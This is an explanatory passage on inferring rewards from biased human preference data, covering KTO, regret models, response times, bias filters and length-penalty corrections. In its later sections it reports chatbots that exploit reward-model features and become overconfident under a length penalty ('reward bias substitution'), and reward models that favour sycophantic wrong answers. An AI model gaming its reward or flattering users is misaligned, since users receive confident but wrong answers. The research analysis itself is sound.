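Any model of annotators' biases will be somewhat wrong, so a developer needs to know how much damage a small mistake can do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one alarming result and one reassuring one about this. They measure the mistake by the KL divergence between the person's predicted and real behaviour.

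When people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, even an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The case constructed to show this changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Real people's biases are unlikely to line up with a dataset that way.

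The reassuring result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strongly behaviour responds to reward. Better models of people then guarantee a tighter limit on the error.

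The researchers also tested this with a simple spacecraft-landing game. They recorded ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. They inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as they shifted their assumed model of the players from near-perfect play toward this imitation. The result is encouraging, but the reward was a single number and the researchers knew which direction counted as an improvement.

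Both theorems assume that only one reward fits best once the model of the person is correct. They therefore show the effect of a small error in b, but not how to find b. In the length example, an error in b carries over directly to v. If a developer thinks that length misleads Karl by 0.15 per 100 words when the true figure is 0.25, the corrected reward still contains a bonus of 0.10 per 100 words that Karl doesn't want. At τ = 0.1, this bonus gives an answer that is 300 words longer about 20 times the weight it should have.

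Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biases can even help an observer infer a person's reward, if the observer knows what the biases are. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control, in 20 small random environments. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed more about the person's reward than perfect rationality did.

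The Bradley-Terry model shows how mistakes can carry information about preferences. An annotator who never made mistakes would choose the better answer every time, whether it was better by 1 or by 3. An annotator with β = 1 makes fewer mistakes when the gap is 3, so their error rate indicates the size of the gap. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four rewards they had, so an observer learned almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed, so their driving gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

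But a wrong assumption can do a lot of harm. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as rational with random error, the inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. If a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further away, assuming random error leads to the conclusion that they don't much care about the large one. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave better inferences, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming random error.

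This supports modeling biases, as Horter and colleagues do by replacing the fixed β with one that varies across language-model comparisons, but it doesn't identify which biases to include. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward, and anyone who estimated it with a mistaken theory of bias would go on believing the theory. To choose the right model of bias for length, developers would already need to know whether the annotators are like Rosa or like Karl.

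### What could tell Rosa and Karl apart

Other evidence can do what the original choices can't. The table shows how four kinds would bear on the two annotators.

| Evidence | Rosa, who values length | Karl, who is misled by it | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with verified answers | Ignores length when asked only about accuracy | Still favours the longer answer | The same mistake occurs on other questions |
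| The same question again | Repeats her choice | Repeats his choice | Doesn't separate them |
| Randomly assigned reading time | Favours length as much as before | Favours length less when he has more time | More time reduces mistakes without changing tastes |
| A second choice after an explanation | Keeps her choice | Changes his mind | The explanation informs people without pressuring them |

Verified facts are the strongest evidence because they establish what the annotator was trying to do. Suppose annotators judge only which answer is more accurate, and length still shifts their log-odds by 0.20 per 100 words after the developer accounts for which answers are correct. This shift can't be a taste for long answers, so b is 0.20. If the same mistake affects their ordinary choices, where γ is 0.25, v is only 0.05. In the simulations by Biechy and colleagues, an observer who could see whether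 each option succeeded also learned to distinguish the two kinds of user.

Repeating the question doesn't help tell Rosa and Karl apart, since both pass consistency checks. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that another sign of a genuine preference is that it predicts what people do elsewhere. A developer could check whether annotators who choose long answers at work also ask for them when they use a chatbot themselves. Rosa presumably would, but Karl might too if he believes longer answers are more careful.

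Randomizing which side of the screen an answer appears on tests for position effects but not for length effects. For length, a developer can randomly assign people a short or a long reading time, like the twenty seconds and five minutes in the earlier example. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that choices made after longer thought are better evidence of what they want. On that assumption, if the effect of length fades with more reading time, people were probably using length as a shortcut. But time can also change tastes, since someone with five minutes to spare may really enjoy a longer answer more than someone in a hurry.

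A more drastic option is to change what people experience and see whether they learn from it. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, who discount bad results from an option they already trust. When the researchers forced that option to fail repeatedly, unbiased users soon gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it. The groups were easy to tell apart after 16 to 27 rounds. The test can't identify some biases, such as sometimes overlooking successes but always noticing failures, because forced failures affect users with that bias and unbiased users in the same way. The researchers say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes.

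A gentler method is to explain the possible mistake and ask again, as in the experiment with padded answers proposed earlier. Whether annotators' second thoughts deserve more authority than their first is a philosophical question, but it is also hard to know why annotators change or keep their answers. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied choices between gambles that often violate a standard principle of rationality. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. Those participants might have understood the problem better, or they might have deferred to a psychologist. Keeping the original choice isn't conclusive either. Some annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* failed to notice that someone had swapped their choices, and they might also have defended choices they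 never made.

A developer could check for pressure by giving a random half of the annotators an argument for the shorter answer and the other half an argument for the longer one. If Karl's mistake is common, the argument for the shorter answer should change many more minds. If the two arguments persuade about the same number of people, the annotators' second choices mostly reflect what they have just read.

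## Reward learning with behavioural models of choice

Choices alone can't show whether an annotator enjoys long answers or is misled by them, so a developer has to assume something about how people choose. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that people make random errors. Tan and colleagues object that people also systematically choose against their interests, through framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion, and they think psychological theories describe these patterns better. Several research groups have replaced Bradley-Terry with a formula from psychology or economics.

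A behavioural model of choice can have opposite effects depending on what the developer uses it to describe. If it describes how annotators go wrong, the developer can use it to infer what they wanted from their choices, which removes the bias. If it describes what people value, and the developer trains the chatbot to score highly by that standard, the bias becomes part of the chatbot's goal.

### Loss aversion as part of the goal

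The best-known example of the second use starts from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with money gambles. They found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. Someone who expected a $1,000 bonus and gets $900 may experience it as losing $100. In the 1992 version of the theory, the value of an outcome z, given a reference point z₀, is

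gains: value = (z − z₀)^0.88

losses: value = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Both numbers are medians, and people vary. With these values, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. Ignoring how people distort probabilities, someone with these values would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only for a chance to win at least about $251.

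*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which has no separate reward model. The reward r of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the chatbot's probability of writing it now and its probability before training, so an answer that has become twice as likely has a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the chatbot's own answers, which is the KL divergence of the current chatbot from the chatbot before training.

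The exponent in the original function made training numerically unstable, so the researchers replaced it with a logistic curve, which also flattens out in both directions:

answer marked good: value = w(good) × logistic(s × (r − z₀))

answer marked bad: value = w(bad) × logistic(s × (z₀ − r))

Here, s controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two weights replace the 2.25. A developer who wants loss aversion makes w(bad) larger than w(good). Training maximizes the total value, so it makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

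The method needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When Ethayarajh and colleagues had comparisons between answers instead, they marked every winner good and every loser bad, which they call a naive assumption. An excellent answer that narrowly lost to a better one would count as bad.

None of this estimates what people would have said without loss aversion. Suppose an answer contains an explanation worth 1 to a user and an irritating aside worth −0.6. If both count equally, the answer is worth 0.4. A loss-averse user who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains values it at −0.35 and presses thumbs-down. A correction would divide the loss by 2.25 and recover the 0.4, but KTO trains the chatbot to avoid the answer. If the developer also raises w(bad), loss aversion counts twice, once in the user's rating and again in the training.

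So KTO includes loss aversion in its objective and doesn't correct for it. However, the default weights on good and bad answers are equal, which switches loss aversion off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two standard tests when Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the weight on good answers and kept the weight on bad ones at 1.

| Weight on good answers | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
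|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

In the first row, bad answers count twice as much as good ones, close to the human figure of 2.25, and the reasoning score is the worst. The researchers recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, though they think extra weight on bad answers may help with tasks such as preventing toxic text. These tests measure ability, so they don't show how people value answers. But KTO's good results on them evidently didn't come from copying human loss aversion.

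The shape of the curve mattered more, and replacing the logistic curve with a straight line lowered the reasoning score to 6.1%. Examples on the flat parts of the logistic curve have little influence on training. When s × (r − z₀) is 5, an example has about a thirty-eighth of the influence it has at zero. This can protect the chatbot from mislabelled examples, which often look extreme. It offers less protection from a bias that annotators share, because labels that consistently favour long answers are an easy pattern to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights, KTO pushes the chatbot toward the majority's choice when labels conflict, so if three in four people mark the fallacious answer to the Linda problem as good, KTO makes the chatbot more likely to give that answer.

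### How well KTO has held up

Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers using the Bradley-Terry formula but, like KTO, without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The largest difference they highlight was in school maths, where KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. On one model, KTO still did better after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. Without an earlier round of ordinary fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer and more rambling, while KTO kept their length about the same. Avoiding that extra length in training is useful, but it doesn't correct a preference for length in the labels.

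Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as effective in practice but reports better results from its own method, which has fewer settings to tune. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on people's preferences among summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. An AI judge compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. When the models' initial training used only Reddit posts, KTO's summaries won 51% of these comparisons and DPO's won 38%. When it used both kinds of text, DPO's won 69% and KTO's won 55%. The choice of initial training text often mattered more than the choice of preference-tuning method.

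*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about variants of DPO. It tested 20 of them on a small model, with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original. KTO is more distinct than most of these variants. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) tries to rewrite training objectives in a common form, and lists KTO as irreducible, while DPO and several variants reduce to that form. But a distinct formula isn't necessarily a better account of people. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

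They also argue that DPO and a common version of RLHF already imply value functions with a reference point and loss aversion. Even so, a chatbot trained with such methods may not act loss-averse. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models gambles that combined a possible gain with a possible loss. The models' loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.585, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally, and all were far below the human benchmark. The study didn't compare training methods, but it shows why we should distinguish loss aversion in the training formula from loss aversion in the finished model.

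KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, which describes how people perceive probability. People tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight. For example, they may treat a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100 as if the chances were 50% and 30%. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) deliberately adds this distortion to training. Its method limits how much a change in any one token's probability can count, and regularly updates the reference model.

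Training on a fixed set of answers normally gives worse results than training on fresh ones, but the method closed that gap on a test of following instructions. One version also trained more than six times faster than its fresh-answer equivalent. The results are weaker as evidence about human perception, because updating the reference model produced most of the improvement and the method also helped with maths, where correctness doesn't depend on how anyone perceives probabilities. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort probabilities about text as they do probabilities about money. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, but accept it because their main aim is a better chatbot.

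### Judging a path by where it leads

Some apparent mistakes come from the researcher's formula. In robotics and games, annotators often compare short clips of behaviour, and most algorithms assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people look at how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour. The two rules are

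summed reward: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(total₁ − total₂)

regret: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (total + V(end))

where V is the highest total still achievable from a given position. A clip in which every action was the best one available has a regret of zero.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives toward the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car begins on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the car loses 10 points for a crash and 2 for a scrape, and the scrape was unavoidable.

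| | Drives at the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable total at the start | 0 | −2 |
| Points during the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best achievable total at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

Under the summed-reward rule, an annotator picks the first clip 88% of the time, because the car hasn't lost any points yet. Under the regret rule, the annotator almost always picks the second. Most people would surely pick the second too. A developer who assumed summed reward would have to treat that sensible choice as an error or infer that the annotator wants the car to scrape walls.

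Modelling choices by regret therefore corrects the developer's mistake about how annotators choose, rather than a mistake by the annotators. In a grid-based game, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, and the policies learned with it suited people's aims better. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited choices made according to regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the annotators' own. Summed reward lacks this guarantee in some settings, including when each clip is a single step.

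The regret rule assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when annotators know little about the task. In settings that involve luck, the full formula also scores a decision regardless of how it turned out, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The formula would not fit annotators who were impressed by the win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they do, as the later delivery-game experiments tried to show.

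For most chatbot comparisons, these rules give the same result. Knox and colleagues show that they agree when both clips have the same starting point, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing after the answer counts. Regret might matter for an unfinished conversation or a coding task stopped halfway, but it can't explain or remove a length effect in finished answers.

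### What annotators expect the AI to do next

Regret is calculated as if the AI will behave perfectly after the clip ends, but annotators may not expect it to. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes replacing the best achievable total reward with the total that the annotator expects this particular AI to achieve. Its example is a choice between a short road along a cliff and a long road away from it. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver, but if annotators choose it because they overestimate the car's driving ability, training could produce a car that takes that road and drives off the edge.

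The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect choices. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Everyone then compared clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

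The video could be an anchor that biased people or information that corrected them. For the researchers, that depends on whether it represents how the AI really behaves. They recommend showing annotators a fair sample of the current policy's behaviour, and warn that hiding its failures would be manipulation. An annotator who thinks a chatbot almost never gets dates wrong has some reason to prefer its confident answer about when the bridge opened. Seeing the chatbot's real error rate might change that preference before it enters the data, so nobody would have to adjust the choice afterwards.

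Accurate beliefs usually helped in the paper's simulations, but not always. When the simulated AI moved randomly half the time, annotators who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for annotators who expected no random moves. When the AI moved randomly only 10% of the time, annotators who expected no random moves produced a score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for those who expected the correct amount. A developer who changes annotators' expectations should therefore check that the trained policy improves.

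### How long a choice takes

Other researchers also use the time an annotator takes to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the evidence is a running tally that starts at zero. The tally drifts toward the better answer at a speed equal to the difference in reward between the two answers, with random fluctuations. The person chooses one answer if the tally reaches ½ and the other if it reaches −½.

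This version gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, but it also predicts the average decision time. The two are related by

reward gap = (share choosing the answer − ½) / average time

A gap of 0.405 produces a 60% share and an average choice time of 0.247 in the model's units. A gap of 3 produces a 95% share and an average time of 0.151. Fast choices therefore indicate strong preferences. Choice times are helpful when nearly everyone picks the same answer, because how much better they find it is then hard to infer from the share.

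*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times in a simpler learning problem, linear bandits. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) designs the training loss so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that choices between two answers alone aren't always enough to adapt to a new person's rewards, and that adding response times solves this problem.

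However, response times could make some biases worse. Suppose Karl and people like him glance at two equally good answers and choose the longer one in 60% of cases, taking half the time the model predicts. The formula then gives the longer answer an advantage of 0.81 instead of 0.405. Their haste counts as evidence of a strong preference, although it is a reason to distrust the choice. Long answers also take longer to read, so a developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time. Using response times to measure how strong a preference is assumes that people decide carefully, and the times don't show whether they did.

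### Trusting some choices less than others

Horter and colleagues use the rationality parameter to reduce the influence of biased choices. Earlier researchers had varied β with the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback or the difficulty of the question. Horter and colleagues also consider which answer the annotator chose. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the developer sets

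β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On their larger dataset, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula comes close to sorting choices into trusted and ignored.

To see what this does, take four annotators who answer the Linda problem, three of whom choose the fallacious answer. Let x be the reward of the fallacious answer minus the reward of the correct one. Write β(b) for the value given to the three biased choices and β(u) for the value given to the unbiased one. The loss is

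−3 × ln logistic(β(b) × x) − ln logistic(−β(u) × x)

At x = 0, the slope of this loss is (β(u) − 3β(b))/2. The loss has a single minimum, which is at a negative x only if this slope is positive. The correct answer therefore gets the higher reward only if β(b) is less than a third of β(u). In the table, β(u) is 1.

| β for the three biased choices | Reward advantage of the fallacious answer |
|---|---|
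| 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.74 |
| 0.05 | −2.45 |

Lowering β for all four choices only enlarges every reward gap in proportion, as with the 60:40 split at the start, so the fallacious answer still has the higher reward.

The method is better understood as a filter than as a model of how people choose. A low β normally means that someone chooses almost at random, but people who fall for the Linda problem are predictably wrong. The formula's outputs also aren't valid probabilities, because β depends on the choice that the formula is supposed to predict. In the row where β(b) is 0.2, the formula gives a 46% chance of choosing the fallacious answer and a 68% chance of choosing the correct one, which add up to more than 100%. The filter may still work, but we can't treat the fitted reward as an estimate of what unbiased annotators would have chosen. As β(b) approaches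 zero, the correct answer's advantage grows without limit, because votes for the fallacious answer get almost no weight.

### How well the filter worked

Horter and colleagues tested the filter mainly on the larger of their two question sets, with simulated annotators. They trained a reward model on the simulated labels and used it to train a chatbot. The table shows how often the chatbot picked the correct answer to new questions. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

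| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The figures for a fixed β are close to what the formulas predict. When the labels are evenly split, neither answer has an advantage and the chatbot is right about half the time. When the labels favour the biased answer three to one, its reward advantage is 1.10. The researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.04, so the best policy under that reward multiplies the biased answer's relative probability by e^(1.10/0.04), or more than 800 billion. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, since they only rescale the reward. Values assigned at random also did no better.

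An experiment on the smaller dataset supports making β depend on the chosen answer. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the chatbot was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. Such a β is the same for everyone who answers a given question, so it can't give more weight to the minority who got it right. When β depended only on the chosen answer, the chatbot was right 54.6% of the time. The experiment used only 21 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

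The improvement didn't noticeably harm the chatbot's performance on a separate truthfulness test. The method also worked with a second model, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 60.0% after training. Some of what a chatbot learned from the smaller dataset carried over to anchoring questions from the larger one, where it got 44.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

The method is limited mainly by the accuracy of its judge, which identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time on the larger dataset. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the filter improved the chatbot's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. The overall figure of 67.6% therefore combines results for biases that the method almost eliminated with results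 for others that it hardly changed.

Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores and recalculated β. Even when the judge was only 57% accurate, its correct scores moved β further in the right direction than its wrong ones moved it in the wrong direction. They conclude that the method tolerates a poor judge, but they didn't retrain the chatbot with these scores. A small average benefit also isn't enough to overturn a three-to-one majority, which requires β for the biased choices to be less than a third of β for the others.

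The researchers also relied on data that developers often lack. They chose k and θ using questions with known answers. On the larger dataset, they checked the judge on 20 annotated examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it was consistently wrong. This kind of check is possible only for biases that someone has already named, and Tan and colleagues worry that any list of known biases will leave out important ones. The chatbot only had to choose between A and B, so the experiments don't show whether the filter works on the long, open-ended answers that people usually compare.

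This could go wrong with length, for example. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the longer answer, the filter reverses the result once β for those choices falls below two-thirds of β for the rest. A judge that moderately discounts choices of longer answers, setting β to 0.5 for the 60 and 1 for the others, gives the shorter answer a reward advantage of 0.37. If the 60 annotators are like Karl, the new ranking may be an improvement, although two equally good answers should have received equal rewards. If they are like Rosa, the reward model ranks the answers in the opposite order to what most annotators wanted.

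## Removing named biases from reward models

Horter and colleagues' filter requires a judgment about every recorded choice. A simpler approach reduces the influence of a named feature, such as length, on the reward, without a theory of how annotators decide. These methods need few resources and usually change the feature they target, but it is much less clear whether they lead to better chatbots.

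### Charging for length

The most direct method subtracts a charge for each token:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (tokens/100)

The developer chooses λ. A 2025 method called post-hoc reward calibration instead fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it, which allows for a length effect that levels off. Both methods work when the finished reward model scores an answer, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it. A developer can also train a reward model with two outputs, one that follows length and one that avoids it, and then score answers with only the second.

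A uniform length penalty introduces errors when extra length improves answers to some prompts more than others. Suppose a reward model correctly adds 0.5 for every extra 100 words of step-by-step instructions and nothing for extra words about a single fact. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and their answers vary equally in length, the average bonus is 0.25 per 100 words. Subtracting 0.25 per 100 words from every answer removes the overall correlation between reward and length, so the correction looks complete. But it makes the reward model wrong about both kinds of prompt, because it halves the bonus for fuller instructions and penalizes longer answers about facts.

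A 2025 study led by Yuyan Bu, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, looked at prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. According to Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing answer lengths in the training data and using the two-output design each more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts and lowered overall accuracy. After training with the balanced data, the chatbot gave answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. The chatbot lost 45% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and won 25%.

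Bu's own method keeps the length output but learns how much weight to give it on each prompt. A chatbot trained this way beat one trained on the uncorrected reward by 37% to 28%, with somewhat shorter answers. We would expect this if the value of length depends on the prompt, but the result comes from a single training run.

Lamparth's group found a similar problem when they applied post-hoc calibration to five reward models. On a set of general requests, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. But a chatbot in training only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

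The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. Calibration improved the picks of two reward models, worsened those of two others and made no clear difference to the fifth. These changes were all below two percentage points, though one reward model's accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points. The method's developers had reported better results, with chatbots trained on calibrated scores gaining roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate.

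### Training on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which the unwanted feature loses. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner as the winner. To keep the data from becoming too unusual, they mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

Disagreement between the reward models and the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but the effect varied by feature.

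| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The earlier comparison showed that the reward models had not originally favored lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the new examples moved them further from human judgment.

Using the rewritten pairs also means assuming that annotators would still prefer the winner to the rewritten loser, though no annotator compared the two. That is fairly safe for vagueness, since making a losing answer vaguer is unlikely to make it win. It is less safe for lists, because some annotators might have preferred the losing answer once it had a list. In a sample of the original training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

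Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed. Training against several features at once also improved the results for length, jargon and vagueness. These results are for reward models, though, not for a chatbot trained with them.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change the reward model's internal representation of an answer. This is a long list of numbers, h, which the last layer converts into a score. To find the direction that represents length, they average h over long correct answers to maths questions and subtract the average over short correct answers to the same questions. They scale the result to length 1 and call it p. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they replace h with

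h′ = h − α(p·h)p

p·h measures how much of h lies along p, and α = 1 removes all of it. For example, let h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), and suppose the last layer doubles the first number and adds the second. The original score is 10. Removing the part of h along p leaves (0, 4), which scores 4.

The researchers tested five reward models on maths questions, each with a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one. An older model, DeBERTa, ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models ranked it higher less often when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

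Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both the older and newer models.

The same method works on the bias against hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. Removing the hedging direction reduced both effects.

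How much of a bias to remove depends on the reward model. In a related test, the researchers labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they got right. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 and fell to almost zero with α = 1.5. For another, it stayed at 0.35 with α = 0.5 but fell to 0.13 with α = 1. A developer would need questions with known answers to find the right setting.

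Removing the length direction slightly lowered general accuracy, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on the RewardBench 2 test. Fein's group describe this as no worse than the original within a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard.

In the test with 64 answers per prompt, the method improved four of the five reward models' picks on general requests, but the fifth model's corrected picks won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original ones. Average accuracy on maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

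Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### A shorter and less accurate chatbot

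Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects a chatbot during training. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and one of the newer reward models, subtracting λ from the reward for every 100 tokens. They set τ to 0.02 and did four training runs at each of three values of λ. For each trivia question, the chatbot had to write an answer and state the probability that it was correct.

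| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. But at λ = 8, trivia accuracy was 15 points lower than without the penalty. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty barely changed either, so the penalty caused both declines.

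Lamparth's group call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction reduces one unwanted feature and optimization increases another. They argue that the reward model favours confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. This is plausible, but the chatbot became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and lost accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points.

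The researchers didn't directly test whether the chatbot was exploiting a reward for confidence. Training for brevity might have harmed its recall of facts in some other way. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Still, the drop in accuracy is a serious drawback of the penalty, whatever caused it.

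### How removing a length bonus can increase confidence

A small example shows how substitution could happen without any change in the reward for confidence. Let L be an answer's length and C the confidence of its tone, both in standard deviations from the starting chatbot's average. Suppose the reward is 0.10L + 0.08C, and that L and C follow normal distributions with correlation ρ in the starting chatbot's answers. At the optimum, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by τ:

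shift in length = (0.10 + 0.08ρ)/τ

shift in confidence = (0.08 + 0.10ρ)/τ

Hedging makes answers longer, so let ρ = −0.5, and let τ = 0.1. The developer then removes the length bonus and retrains from the same starting point.

| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length bonus in place | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Length bonus removed | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The confidence bonus is 0.08 in both rows. It has more effect in the second because the length bonus, now removed, had favoured longer answers, which contained more hedges. In general, removing a length bonus of size a changes average confidence by −ρa/τ, which is +0.5 here. Confidence wouldn't change if it were uncorrelated with length, and it would fall if longer answers were more confident.

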